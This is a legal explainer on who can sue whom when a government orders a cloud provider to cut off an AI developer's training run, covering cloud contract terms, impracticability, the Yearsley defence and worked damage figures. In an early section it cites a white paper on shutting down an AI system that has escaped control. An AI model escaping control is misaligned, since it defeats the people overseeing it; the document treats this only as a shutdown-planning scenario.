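# Liability shields for cloud providers that cut off an AI developer on government orders

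## Who can sue whom when a government has an AI developer cut off

A liability shield for a cloud provider is a legal rule that protects a company renting out computers when it cuts off a customer on a government's orders. Such rules matter for artificial intelligence because many AI developers train their models on machines rented from providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A government that wants to stop a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model) can order the developer to stop, or it can go to the provider, which can suspend the machines whether or not the developer agrees. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing for policymakers, point out that whoever has technical control over a shutdown may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. This creates a legal problem because a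 provider that obeys the government breaks off a service it promised to the developer.

Suppose a federal official calls a cloud provider's on-call lawyer at 11 p.m., then sends a two-page letter ordering the provider to suspend a cluster of 50,000 chips by 3 a.m. An AI developer is six weeks into a training run on that cluster. The letter cites a statute that the lawyer has never seen in connection with a cloud contract. At 2:30 a.m. the provider revokes the developer's credentials and the run stops. The developer loses its unsaved work, its engineers cannot reach the saved copies of the model, and the products it runs from the same account go down.

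A halt order is a binding government instruction to suspend a developer's computing. The letter counts as one only if it is binding. The provider followed it and cut off the developer, its paying customer. The developer also has customers, who have built its models into their products. Lenders financed the provider's chips, and a landlord often owns the building.

A government may also write to the data centre operator. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six levels of response to an AI system that has escaped control. At the second level, the developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network or revokes its credentials. At the fourth, the data centre operator shuts down the facility. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it and runs it on leased capacity, and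 the model's original maker controls neither the adapted system nor the hardware. The firm that leases the machines has the contract to enforce. The original maker is not a party to that contract, though it could lose licence fees.

### The possible claims

| Who sues whom | What for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer sues provider | Breach of the computing contract; damage to its models or its business | The contract may permit the suspension, or the order may excuse it |
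| Developer sues government | Cancellation of the order; compensation | Different courts hear the two claims |
| Provider sues government | Fees lost during the halt | The government never promised to pay for this cluster |
| Provider sues developer | Fees for the suspended period | The developer received nothing for the money |
| Developer's customers sue developer | Loss of the service they bought | Their contracts may cap or exclude damages |
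| Developer's customers sue provider | The same loss | They have no contract with the provider |
| Lenders and landlord sue provider | Missed loan payments and rent | Very little, since the halt order does not cancel these debts |

The claim most likely to worry the provider's lawyers is one by the developer. The developer could sue for breach of contract, seeking the extra cost of renting machines elsewhere, the cost of repeating lost work, and perhaps the profits it would have made had the model been ready on time. Cloud contracts usually cap damages and exclude lost profits, so the developer's lawyers would also look for a claim in tort, the law of wrongs that do not depend on a contract. They might allege negligence if a careless shutdown corrupted the saved model, or conversion, the wrongful withholding of property, if the provider refused to hand over the files. Both claims would be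 difficult because many states bar negligence claims for purely financial loss between companies that have a contract, and courts differ on how far conversion applies to digital files.

The developer may also care more about getting the machines back than about money. It can ask a judge to order the provider to restore service, and a rule that bars only damages does not block that request. The provider could then be under an agency's order to keep the cluster off while the developer asks a court to have it turned back on, though a judge would probably want to hear from the agency first.

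The developer has two main ways to sue the government. It can ask a federal district court to set the order aside as unlawful, which may end the halt but brings no damages. To seek compensation, it would ordinarily sue in the Court of Federal Claims and argue that the halt took its property. An ordinary tort suit against the United States would probably fail, because Congress has kept the government immune from claims over interference with contract rights and over officials' policy judgements.

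A shield against the developer's claims does not replace the fees a provider loses during a halt or cover the bills it still owes. If the developer pays $1 million a day and the halt lasts sixty days, the provider may have a complete defense to the developer's claim for damages and still be $60 million short, because a party whose performance the law excuses generally cannot charge for what it did not supply. A contract can change that result with a "take-or-pay" term, which makes the customer pay for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it, but the developer would argue that it never had the chance to use the capacity. Meanwhile, the provider's loan payments and rent still fall due, and being short of money does not excuse missing them.

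Downstream customers will mostly seek compensation from the developer, because their contracts are with it. Some have begun to prepare for a shutdown by adding kill-switch-like provisions to their contracts with AI vendors, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. Such a contract is a natural place to settle who pays for a shutdown. The developer will try to add whatever it pays its customers to its own claim against the provider.

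### Why a taking is a claim against the government

A taking is government appropriation of private property, or regulation with an equivalent effect. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for it. A company that only followed government orders generally does not share that duty.

The standard authority is *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.*, a 1940 Supreme Court decision. A contractor had built dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government, and landowners sued it because the work had washed away part of their land. The Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out what Congress had validly authorised. If the government had taken the land, the landowners could claim compensation from the government.

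A contractor can still be liable for the harm it does if it goes beyond its instructions or if those instructions lacked valid authority. Private companies that Congress has empowered to take land, such as builders of gas pipelines, must also pay for what they take. A provider under a halt order acquires none of the developer's property, so it resembles the dike builder in *Yearsley* more than the pipeline company. But the dike builder was working for the government under a contract, whereas the provider has been told to act against its own customer, and it would have to persuade a court that *Yearsley* covers that situation.

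### Defence, immunity and indemnity

Lawyers use "shield" for several kinds of protection, and a provider needs to know which kind it has. A defence is a reason why the defendant should win. An immunity, in the strict sense, is a right not to face the lawsuit at all. An indemnity is a promise by someone else, here the government, to pay what the defendant is found to owe.

The Supreme Court's *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026) concerned the difference between a defence to liability and an immunity from suit. Detainees sued GEO, a company that runs immigration detention centres for the federal government, alleging that it had forced them to work. GEO relied on *Yearsley*, and when the trial judge refused to apply it, GEO tried to appeal at once. The Court ruled on 25 February 2026 that it could not, because *Yearsley* gives a contractor "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit".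 Defendants can often appeal the denial of an immunity straight away because an appeal court cannot restore a right to avoid trial after the trial has happened, whereas it can still correct a mistake about a defence after the final judgment.

After *GEO*, a company wrongly denied the shield must normally go through a full trial before it can appeal. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*, describes this as the question at issue for contractors. Illinois Lawyer Now, in *When can a defendant immediately appeal a denied defense in federal court* (2026), says the ruling matters mainly for the timing of appeals and for leverage in litigation, which seems right for a provider. A developer whose claim survives a motion to dismiss can demand the provider's internal messages and question its engineers under oath. Many companies would pay to avoid that, even with a good chance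 of winning in the end.

A second difference may matter more for halt orders. The opinion also distinguished *Yearsley* from immunities because immunities protect even unlawful conduct, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*. A contractor has the *Yearsley* defence only if it acted lawfully and within what the government authorised. If the agency had no power to send the midnight letter, a defence of that kind may fail the provider, whereas an immunity could still hold.

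Lawyers and legislators also use "immunity" more loosely, for any rule that defeats a claim against the protected party. A statute that grants "immunity" may therefore let a provider avoid trial or only give it a defense at trial, and courts decide which from the statute's wording.

Under an indemnity, the developer can still sue the provider and win, but the government reimburses the provider for what it owes. Whether the indemnity also covers legal costs depends on its terms. It usually does not cover the provider's lost fees, since the provider does not owe those to anyone else. The promise must also come from an official with authority to make it. The Antideficiency Act, a federal law against spending money that Congress has not provided, generally forbids open-ended promises of this sort unless another statute allows them. An informal assurance given by telephone is therefore probably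 unenforceable.

If a cloud provider's only protection is a defence that depends on the order being valid, its lawyer has three hours to predict the answer to a question that judges may argue over for years. The job is manageable if the law gives immunity to companies that act in good faith, meaning that they honestly, and usually also reasonably, believed the order was lawful. The lawyer can then check who signed the letter, call the agency back on a known number and read the statute. If the protection is an indemnity, a promise to cover the provider's losses, the lawyer looks for the law that authorises the promise and the money to pay for it.

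A provider that cannot work out in time whether it could be sued may well refuse to act without a court order. Colgan and colleagues list commercial and legal concerns among the reasons a developer might be unwilling to act, and note that a court order could overcome a data centre operator's refusal but would take time. Because of that delay, a weak liability shield can defeat a halt order even if nobody defies it.

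### The law in December 2026

The United States has no statute that authorises halt orders. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. Their finding shows how little law exists for halting AI, but they studied power supply and models already in use, so it does not settle what an agency could demand of a cloud provider during training.

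The House of Representatives' pending *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order certain AI companies to shut systems down after a serious incident. Its July draft has no liability shield or compensation clause. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and its sponsor wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

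Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a more sweeping bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The pause would come from the statute itself rather than from a halt order. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would penalize any person or entity that tries to violate or circumvent the pause. A provider that kept renting machines to a developer in breach of the pause might therefore be at risk of penalties even if it had not received a letter.

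In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticizes lawmakers for leaving it dangerously unclear who may order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. Until Congress settles these points, an agency that wants a developer cut off has to rely on laws written for other purposes, as the government did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The cloud provider also has to rely on those laws for protection from liability.

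### Five questions for any shield

Congress wrote the existing shields for wartime factories, banks, telephone companies and others. The answers to five questions show how much each shield would help the provider that received the midnight letter.

1. What triggers it? Some shields require a formal order under a named statute, while others also cover a request. In the example the call came before the letter, and a provider that acted on the call alone might have no protection for the time in between.

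2. Whom does it protect? A rule written for "contractors" or "financial institutions" may leave out a cloud company. One that covers the provider may still leave out the landlord who cut the power or the network company that blocked the traffic.

3. Which acts does it cover? Suspending an account is one thing; withholding the saved model or deleting it is another. Shutdowns also vary in breadth, and Feldgoise and colleagues note that one at the infrastructure level can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. If the provider shuts down a whole hall because that is quicker, the other tenants have contracts too, and the order never mentioned them.

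4. Does it survive if a court later holds the order invalid? The developer's first move will often be to attack the order. A shield that falls with the order leaves the provider liable for having trusted the government.

5. Who bears the loss? When a shield defeats the developer's claim, the developer is still out of pocket unless the government compensates it, and the provider is still missing its fees. An indemnity moves the developer's loss to the taxpayer, but the provider's own lost revenue stays where it fell unless the law deals with it separately.

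## The provider's contract and the defence of government prevention

A provider facing a developer's claim would look first at their contract. If the contract allowed the suspension, the provider did not breach it and needs no statute to shield it from a claim for breach. If the contract doesn't address the suspension, a court applies general contract law, which can excuse a party when a government order prevents it from performing. Either defence can defeat the developer's claim for damages, but neither guarantees that the provider will be paid for the idle machines.

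### Standard terms

The big cloud companies' published terms favour the provider. The AWS Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, allows AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use of the service "could subject us, our affiliates, or any third party to liability". The suspension clause does not mention government orders, but a provider that ignored a binding order would probably face penalties, so AWS could rely on the liability wording.

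AWS may also terminate the whole agreement at once "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". The word "requests" makes this power wider than the power to suspend, and its effects are much harsher. AWS normally keeps a departing customer's files for 30 days and lets a customer that has paid its bills retrieve them, but it doesn't promise either when it terminates on this ground. A developer whose account is closed this way has no assurance in the contract that its saved model will still exist the next day. An agency that only wants a pause should ask for a suspension.

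Google's clause is more direct. It lets the company suspend a customer where "required by law or at the request of governmental entities", according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service. Microsoft's standard customer agreement depends more on its force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent performance. The clause lists acts of government among those events. Microsoft's product terms separately allow it to change or end an online service where government requirements make it a hardship to run.

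AWS's force majeure clause covers "acts or orders of government" but does not excuse payment. AWS can therefore use it to stop supplying capacity, but a developer that has promised to pay for that capacity cannot use it to stop paying. Google's May 2026 terms contain a mutual force majeure clause, as ConductAtlas (2026) shows.

Even if the developer proves that AWS broke the agreement, it cannot recover lost profits, revenues or opportunities, or the value of its content, which would include a half-trained model. AWS also limits its total liability to what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. Google's limit is also 12 months of fees, according to ConductAtlas, which warns that a large customer could lose far more than that in an outage. Microsoft has a similar limit for subscriptions. For AWS customers in the European Union, the exclusions and the limit do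 not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

A developer that contracts with AWS's main American company must generally arbitrate disputes instead of going to court, though the arbitrator can order AWS to restore the service as well as pay damages. The developer must also cover AWS's losses from third-party claims about the developer's use of the service, which probably include claims the developer's own customers bring against AWS over the shutdown.

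### The contract between CoreWeave and OpenAI

A developer that spends billions can negotiate better terms. The most useful public example is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025 and CoreWeave filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. By September 2025, the companies' contracts were worth up to about $22.4 billion in total, according to CoreWeave (2025).

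CoreWeave may suspend service to OpenAI only on listed grounds, which include planned outages, non-payment and some government demands. It may suspend service for as long as necessary to obey a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires suspension, or a "legally binding demand" from a regulator that oversees it. The list does not include mere requests, which Google's standard terms cover. If a provider with this contract cut the developer off after the 11 p.m. telephone call but before the letter arrived, it would probably be in breach for those hours unless the call itself was legally binding.

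The parties could still dispute the wording after the letter arrives. If the Secretary of Homeland Security signed it, OpenAI could argue that the department does not oversee cloud companies. CoreWeave would reply that a statute empowering the department to give it binding orders is itself a form of oversight. If a court later struck the order down, OpenAI could also argue that the demand was never "legally binding". The agreement does not settle that point.

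CoreWeave's second defence is its force majeure clause, which covers "government actions or restrictions" without requiring them to be valid. To use it, CoreWeave must show that it could not reasonably work around the problem and that its own negligence did not cause it. It must also notify OpenAI within 24 hours and keep performing whatever obligations it still can.

If CoreWeave suspends service, it must notify OpenAI immediately, unless the law forbids it, share what it knows about the cause, and use its best efforts to restart. If the cause is a law enforcement order, CoreWeave must also cooperate with reasonable requests to challenge the order, so its lawyers may have to help OpenAI oppose the agency that issued it.

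OpenAI stops paying for services it does not receive during a suspension, unless the government ordered the suspension and it results solely from OpenAI's breach of the agreement. Since OpenAI has promised to obey all applicable laws, a halt that followed an illegal training run could leave it paying for idle chips. The two companies might then spend months arguing about who provoked the government, because the answer would determine whether OpenAI owes the fees.

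CoreWeave's warranties expose it to a less obvious risk. It "continuously" warrants that, to its knowledge, it is under no order that would materially harm its ability to perform. A halt order addressed to CoreWeave would make that warranty untrue as soon as it arrived. CoreWeave should still win the argument, because the suspension clause allows it to obey such an order "without being deemed to be in breach", but an exception in the warranty itself would have been safer. CoreWeave also promises to comply with all applicable laws, so defying a valid order would breach the contract too.

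Neither company can normally claim lost revenues or other indirect losses from the other. Neither this exclusion nor the limit on total liability applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. CoreWeave redacted the amount of that limit, the time allowed for curing a breach, and part of what OpenAI would owe after a termination. Prices and quantities are in separate order forms, which the companies treat as confidential and which prevail if they conflict with the main agreement. The order forms could therefore contain a different rule for government shutdowns.

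### Anthropic's minimum payments

Anthropic's obligations to its providers became public when it prepared to sell shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the markets regulator on 26 October and later filed amendments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the amendment of 10 November showed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year of 30 September.

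Anthropic owes the three largest cloud companies minimum amounts whether or not it uses their capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts these commitments at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Spread evenly over the contract periods, they total roughly $34 billion a year, so a 30-day halt at all three would affect about $2.8 billion of spending.

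Anthropic would argue that the minimums require it to pay for capacity it chooses not to use, but not for capacity the provider withholds. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shortfall payments to Google and Amazon are subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions", and an interruption on the provider's side would be an obvious candidate for one. The commitments also run for years, so unless the contracts set shorter periods, Anthropic could make up a lost month by spending more later, and the provider might lose very little.

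The contracts that would answer the question are not public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits to Anthropic's IPO filing, including five financing agreements and a chip lease, but no contract for cloud capacity. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file.

Anthropic can leave the Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreements only if the provider commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it, though it may also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers. A provider that suspended Anthropic without a valid excuse and could not restore service in time would therefore risk losing the whole contract, which in Amazon's case is a $110 billion commitment. The SpaceXAI agreements are easier to leave. Zinner reports that either side may cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in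 early 2027, so a long halt might end the relationship.

A halt could also reduce a developer's income. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If a halt reached the machines that serve its products, its income could fall within days while its minimum payments continued. A developer in that position has a strong reason to fight over fees even when it has little hope of winning damages.

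### When the contract says nothing about governments

If a contract has no term that covers the government's order, the provider must rely on impracticability, the defence that an unforeseen event excuses performance. The usual starting point is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of American contract law. Courts are not bound by it but often follow it.

Section 261 of the Restatement excuses a party if an event makes its performance impracticable without its fault, and the contract was made on the basic assumption that no such event would happen. The contract's language or the circumstances can displace this rule. Section 264 makes the defence easier to establish when a party has to comply with a government order, because it treats the absence of that order as a basic assumption of the contract.

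Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, similarly protects a seller of goods that complies in good faith with a government order "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". Renting computing capacity is probably a service rather than a sale, so a provider would have to ask the court to apply the section by analogy. It has a good case for doing so, because the Code has a matching rule for leases of equipment and the official commentary to section 264 does not require the order to be valid either.

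This protection is valuable when a lawyer has only three hours to read the agency's letter, because the contract defence can still succeed if the agency turns out to have lacked authority, whereas the *Yearsley* defence may fail. But it protects the provider only against a claim for breach of contract, and does not excuse an engineer who carelessly corrupts the saved model.

To use the defence, the provider needs to show four things.

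1. A binding order. The order need not come from a court, and an agency's letter can be enough. A polite request is much weaker ground. The commentary to section 2-615 looks to the seller's honest belief that the order was valid, and treats general acceptance in the trade as the best evidence of it. The first provider to receive a halt order would have no such practice to cite. It should keep a record of whom it called, which statute it read and what advice it received.

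2. A risk that it did not accept. A provider can promise to supply capacity whatever the government does, and a court may hold it to that promise. Broad assurances of uninterrupted service would help the developer, especially if they come with a high price or with a list of excuses that leaves governments out. New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly, which matters because New York law governs the contract between CoreWeave and OpenAI. In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets* (1987), the state's highest court held that such a clause will generally excuse a party only if it specifically includes the event that occurred.

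3. No fault of its own. A provider that broke a security rule and thereby brought on the order would struggle. So would one that encouraged the order to escape an unprofitable contract, since the Code's commentary removes the excuse from a seller who colludes in bringing about the government's action. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all build AI models that compete with those of their customers. If one of them had reported a rival's training run shortly before the halt, the developer would want to see every message it sent to the agency. An honest safety report should not count as collusion, but the provider might have to prove that it was honest.

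4. No reasonable way to perform. If the order covers one cluster and the contract allows work to run on another, the provider may have to move it. If the order covers only training, the provider must keep the developer's products running. The Restatement's commentary also expects good faith efforts, where appropriate, to avoid the order's effect, so a provider should ask for clarification or an exemption. It does not have to risk prosecution to test whether the agency is serious.

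Higher costs alone rarely satisfy the fourth requirement. After the Suez Canal closed in 1956, a shipowner carried wheat to Iran around the Cape of Good Hope and sought extra payment. A federal appeals court denied the claim in *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966) because the longer voyage was more expensive but still practicable. A halt order is different because it makes the promised service illegal.

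### Is a halt still unforeseen?

A provider signing a contract in December 2026 can hardly claim that it never considered a government halt. The *AI Kill Switch Act* is before the House. In June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention.

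The developer would use all this to argue that the provider accepted the risk by signing without a clause about it. *Kel Kim* also supports this argument, because New York's highest court limited the impossibility defence to events that the parties could not have foreseen or guarded against in the contract. So does *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), in which savings banks sued the federal government because Congress had withdrawn accounting treatment that regulators had promised them. A plurality of the Supreme Court rejected the government's impossibility defence, partly because changes in banking regulation were foreseeable when the parties made their agreements.

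The provider can reasonably answer that, unlike an ordinary computing contract, the agreements in *Winstar* existed largely to settle who would bear the risk of regulatory change. The court in *Transatlantic* also held that foreseeing a risk, or even recognising it, does not necessarily show that a party agreed to bear it. Many bills never pass, and a provider cannot tell from a pending one which customer an agency will choose or for how long. Section 264 rightly treats government orders as outside the contract's assumptions, because a company cannot sensibly price every power that Congress might create.

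Pending bills should therefore weaken the defence without destroying it. The date of the contract will matter. OpenAI and CoreWeave signed in May 2025, more than a year before the order to Anthropic. Anthropic's hosting deal with Google dates from March 2026, but the two companies amended it through October, as Sean notes. If the amended contract doesn't address government halts, Anthropic could argue that Google had a chance to add a clause on them after June and did not. Once Congress passes a halt statute, a provider that signs a contract without such a clause will find the defence much harder to use.

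An express clause mostly avoids the foreseeability problem. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas Corp.* (1976), a federal appeals court held that when a contract lists a particular event as an excuse, the event excuses performance even if the parties could foresee it. AWS's standard clause lists government orders and does not require them to be unforeseeable. CoreWeave's list of excuses ends with "any other similar unforeseeable event", so OpenAI could argue that foreseeable government actions do not excuse CoreWeave. *Eastern* supports CoreWeave, but it is not a New York decision. Providers should delete "unforeseeable" from their next contracts.

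### Who pays during the halt, and what happens afterwards

Under section 269 of the Restatement, a temporary order suspends the provider's duty only while the order lasts. The duty ends permanently only if performing later would be materially more burdensome than it would have been without the interruption. A month's halt in a five-year contract is unlikely to meet that test, but a year's halt might if the provider's lease on the building has expired in the meantime.

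The duty to resume makes it risky for the provider to rent the idle cluster to another customer. If the provider rents it out for six months and the agency lifts the order after three weeks, the provider will have caused its own inability to restart. But an idle cluster earns nothing, so the provider could offer short rentals that it can end quickly, probably at a lower price. The contract should specify whether it may do this and who keeps the money.

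If the contract does not address fees, a provider excused from performing is not entitled to payment. A developer that has paid in advance can usually recover the unused part, though the court may adjust the amount as it thinks fair. If the halt lasts long enough to defeat the purpose of the contract, the developer may be free to terminate it.

The result changes if the government sends the order to the developer. If the agency forbids the developer to train while the provider's machines remain on and available, the provider is still performing its side of the contract. The order stops the developer from using what it has bought, but the developer can still pay for it. It could plead frustration of purpose, a related defence for a party whose reason for making the contract has disappeared, but courts rarely accept it. A promise to pay "regardless of actual usage" would make that defence even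 harder to establish.

An agency can therefore shift the cost of a halt by choosing whether to send its order to the provider or the developer, and it may not know it is doing so. The provider is likely to lose the fees if it receives the order, but the developer will probably owe them if the order goes to the developer instead. If the agency writes to both, the parties will argue about which order stopped the service.

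Under AWS's standard terms, what a suspended developer owes also depends on how it buys computing capacity. A customer that rents by the hour should owe nothing for accelerators (the specialised chips used for AI) that AWS has switched off, though it may still owe storage charges. A customer that has reserved capacity is often bound by a take-or-pay term, which requires it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. AWS makes suspended customers responsible for the fees they "incur", though it may choose not to bill them. The developer would argue that it cannot incur a fee for machines it cannot access.

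### A worked example

A hypothetical developer rents 100,000 accelerators at $2.50 an hour each, or $6 million a day. A federal agency sends the provider a binding order, and the machines stay off for 30 days, which affects $180 million in fees. The developer releases its new model late and claims $2 billion in lost profits.

Under standard terms like AWS's, the $2 billion claim fails because the provider can rely on its right to suspend and on the government order, and lost profits are excluded in any case. A limit on total liability equal to the fees from the previous 12 months would not reduce the claim if the developer had been a customer for a full year, since it would have paid $2.19 billion. If it had been renting for only six weeks, the limit would be $252 million. The main dispute would be over the $180 million, which the provider would demand if the developer had reserved the machines.

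Under a negotiated contract with no clause about government orders, the provider would have to prove impracticability. If it succeeded, it would owe no damages but lose $180 million in fees. If it failed, perhaps because it had promised uninterrupted service whatever happened, the developer could claim the extra cost of replacement machines, which would be $72 million for the month at $3.50 an hour elsewhere. But if the order barred this training run on anyone's machines, the developer could not lawfully have moved it, and the provider would argue that the model would have been late anyway.

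That argument also puts the $2 billion claim in doubt. Most large contracts exclude lost profits, and if this one does, the claim normally fails. If the developer had negotiated the exclusion away, it would still have to prove its lost profits with reasonable certainty, which is hard for a product that has never been on sale. It would also have to separate the profits it lost in those 30 days from those it merely earned a month later. The $2 billion figure looks optimistic, but the provider's shareholders would still face uncertainty until the verdict.

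The provider's position is worst if it does more than the government required. Suppose the order covered a training run on 60,000 accelerators, but the provider switched off all 100,000 because that was quicker, including 40,000 that were running the developer's products. The order does not excuse the suspension of those 40,000, so the provider loses $72 million in fees it could have kept earning. The developer can also claim the extra cost of replacing them, $28.8 million at the same prices.

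The developer would also claim for sales lost while its products were down. An exclusion like the one in CoreWeave's agreement would bar that claim unless the provider was grossly negligent or guilty of wilful misconduct. New York law requires more for wilful misconduct than deliberately switching off the wrong machines. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Noble Lowndes International* (1994), the state's highest court held that a similar exception for "willful acts" did not cover a party that had intentionally broken its contract for its own economic benefit. Suspending too many machines in a hurry would probably fall outside that exception too. If the engineers had a list of the right machines and ignored it, the developer could make a serious case for gross negligence.

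| Situation | Fees for the 30 days | The $2 billion claim | Other exposure for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | Nothing due for hourly rental; up to $180 million in dispute for reserved capacity | Fails | Very little |
| Negotiated contract without a government-order clause; impracticability succeeds | Provider loses $180 million | Fails | Refund of fees paid in advance |
| The same contract; impracticability fails | Provider loses $180 million | Barred if the contract excludes lost profits; otherwise very hard to prove | Up to $72 million in replacement costs |
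| Order covers 60,000 accelerators; provider suspends 100,000 | Provider loses $180 million, including $72 million that it could have kept earning | Fails, because the valid part of the order delayed the model | $28.8 million in replacement costs; lost sales if it was grossly negligent |

The table leaves out the developer's possible right to end the contract. Suppose four years remain, worth $8.76 billion in fees, and the market price has fallen to $2.00 an hour. The developer could save about $1.75 billion by renting elsewhere, which may be worth more to it than any damages it could realistically win. It can end the contract if the suspension was a serious breach that the provider could not cure in time. Under a force majeure clause like CoreWeave's, it may not need a breach, because the customer can terminate the affected order once an interruption has lasted 30 consecutive days. The developer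 would not have that right if the agency lifted its order on day 29.

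## Acting on a request, a threat or an invalid order without a statutory shield

In the midnight example, the official telephoned before the letter came, so a provider that cut the developer off straight after the call would have acted on a request. Officials can also threaten companies that keep serving a developer, or issue an order that no statute supports. A provider that acts on any of these has no statute to protect it, so it depends on its contract and on a small body of case law about government pressure.

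### Informal pressure on a supplier

The most helpful precedent for the provider is *Harriscom Svenska, AB v. Harris Corporation* (1993). Judge Cardamone held for a federal appeals court in New York that a radio manufacturer could abandon its distributor's orders under pressure from officials who had never formally told it to stop.

RF Systems, a division of Harris Corporation, made the radios in Rochester and sold them in Iran through Harriscom, a Swedish distributor. Since 1982 the Commerce Department had allowed exports of the model to almost any country. In December 1985 customs officers detained a $663,869 shipment of spare parts bound for Iran, and the State Department began considering whether to put the radio on the Munitions List, which would have subjected it to much stricter export controls. RF Systems negotiated for more than six months and learned that officials cared less about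 the radio than about Iran. In July 1986 it agreed to "voluntarily withdraw from all further sales to the Iranian market". In return the government left the radio off the list and let the company fill three of Harriscom's eight outstanding orders.

Harriscom sued over the other five, arguing that RF Systems had given them up voluntarily, a word RF Systems had used in its own letter. The court rejected this argument because the evidence showed that the government would not have allowed the sales. It held that RF Systems had complied in good faith with the government's "informal requirements", which was enough for impracticability under section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The court said that refusing would have been "unusually foolhardy and recalcitrant", since the government had undoubted power to compel compliance. The contracts also had a force majeure clause covering "governmental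 interference", and RF Systems won without a trial.

The court rejected two further arguments that a developer might try. Harriscom said that RF Systems should have supplied the radios through its Indian licensee, but the court saw little merit in this. So a provider may not have to move a training run to a foreign affiliate to get around an American official's request. Harriscom also pointed to a November 1987 regulation that let existing Iranian contracts go ahead, but the court answered that no contract remained, because the events of July 1986 had already excused performance. That answer is not safe for cloud providers to rely on, because RF Systems had left the Iranian market for good, while a halt of a few weeks normally only suspends a long contract.

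*Harriscom* is of limited help to a provider that gets an 11 p.m. call in December 2026. There, Customs already held the parts, and the State Department could have blocked later shipments by putting the radio on the Munitions List. The provider cannot point to a similar power, because no statute authorises halt orders. If Congress passes one, the case becomes much more useful, because a provider that acted on the call and received a valid letter two hours later could argue that it had anticipated an order it would have had to obey.

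The provider's protection also depends on the contract's wording. "Governmental interference" is broad enough to cover a telephone call, but the "legally binding demand" that lets CoreWeave suspend OpenAI is not. General phrases at the end of a clause, such as "any other event beyond the parties' control," are less reliable because New York courts have read them as covering only events similar to those listed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Courts Offer Little Escape for Contracts Upended by Tariffs*.

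A New York trial judge has gone further than *Harriscom*. Business Courts Blog's *Business Court Force Majeure Opinions* describes his ruling in a dispute between the National Football League's media company and the satellite broadcaster Echostar. He treated pressure from legislators to break a contract as force majeure, although legislators cannot compel a company to do anything on their own. The decision does not bind other judges, but a provider that yielded to pressure from a senator would certainly cite it.

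A company that gives in to threats can find support in an older dissent. Judge Learned Hand (1949) wrote in *L. N. Jackson & Co. v. Royal Norwegian Government*, a case about a cargo of copra, that reprisals could be serious enough to excuse a party from a contract it could still perform. Because this was a dissent, it is persuasive authority at most.

### Obeying the government and working for it

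The *Yearsley* defence, which protected the dike builder on the Missouri River, covers acts that the government lawfully "authorized and directed" (Dorsey & Whitney, *Feb 25 Supreme Court Update*), so it seems to fit a company that did what officials told it to do. GEO, the detention company, argued that the government had authorised and directed its work policies, but the trial judge disagreed (Mayer Brown, 2026).

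In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Navy had hired an advertising agency to send recruiting text messages to people who had agreed to receive them. José Gomez, who said he had never agreed, received one and sued under a federal law that restricts automated messages. The Supreme Court held that a contractor does not share the government's immunity when it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. A provider that suspends 100,000 accelerators when the order covers 60,000 would struggle to rely on *Yearsley* for the other 40,000.

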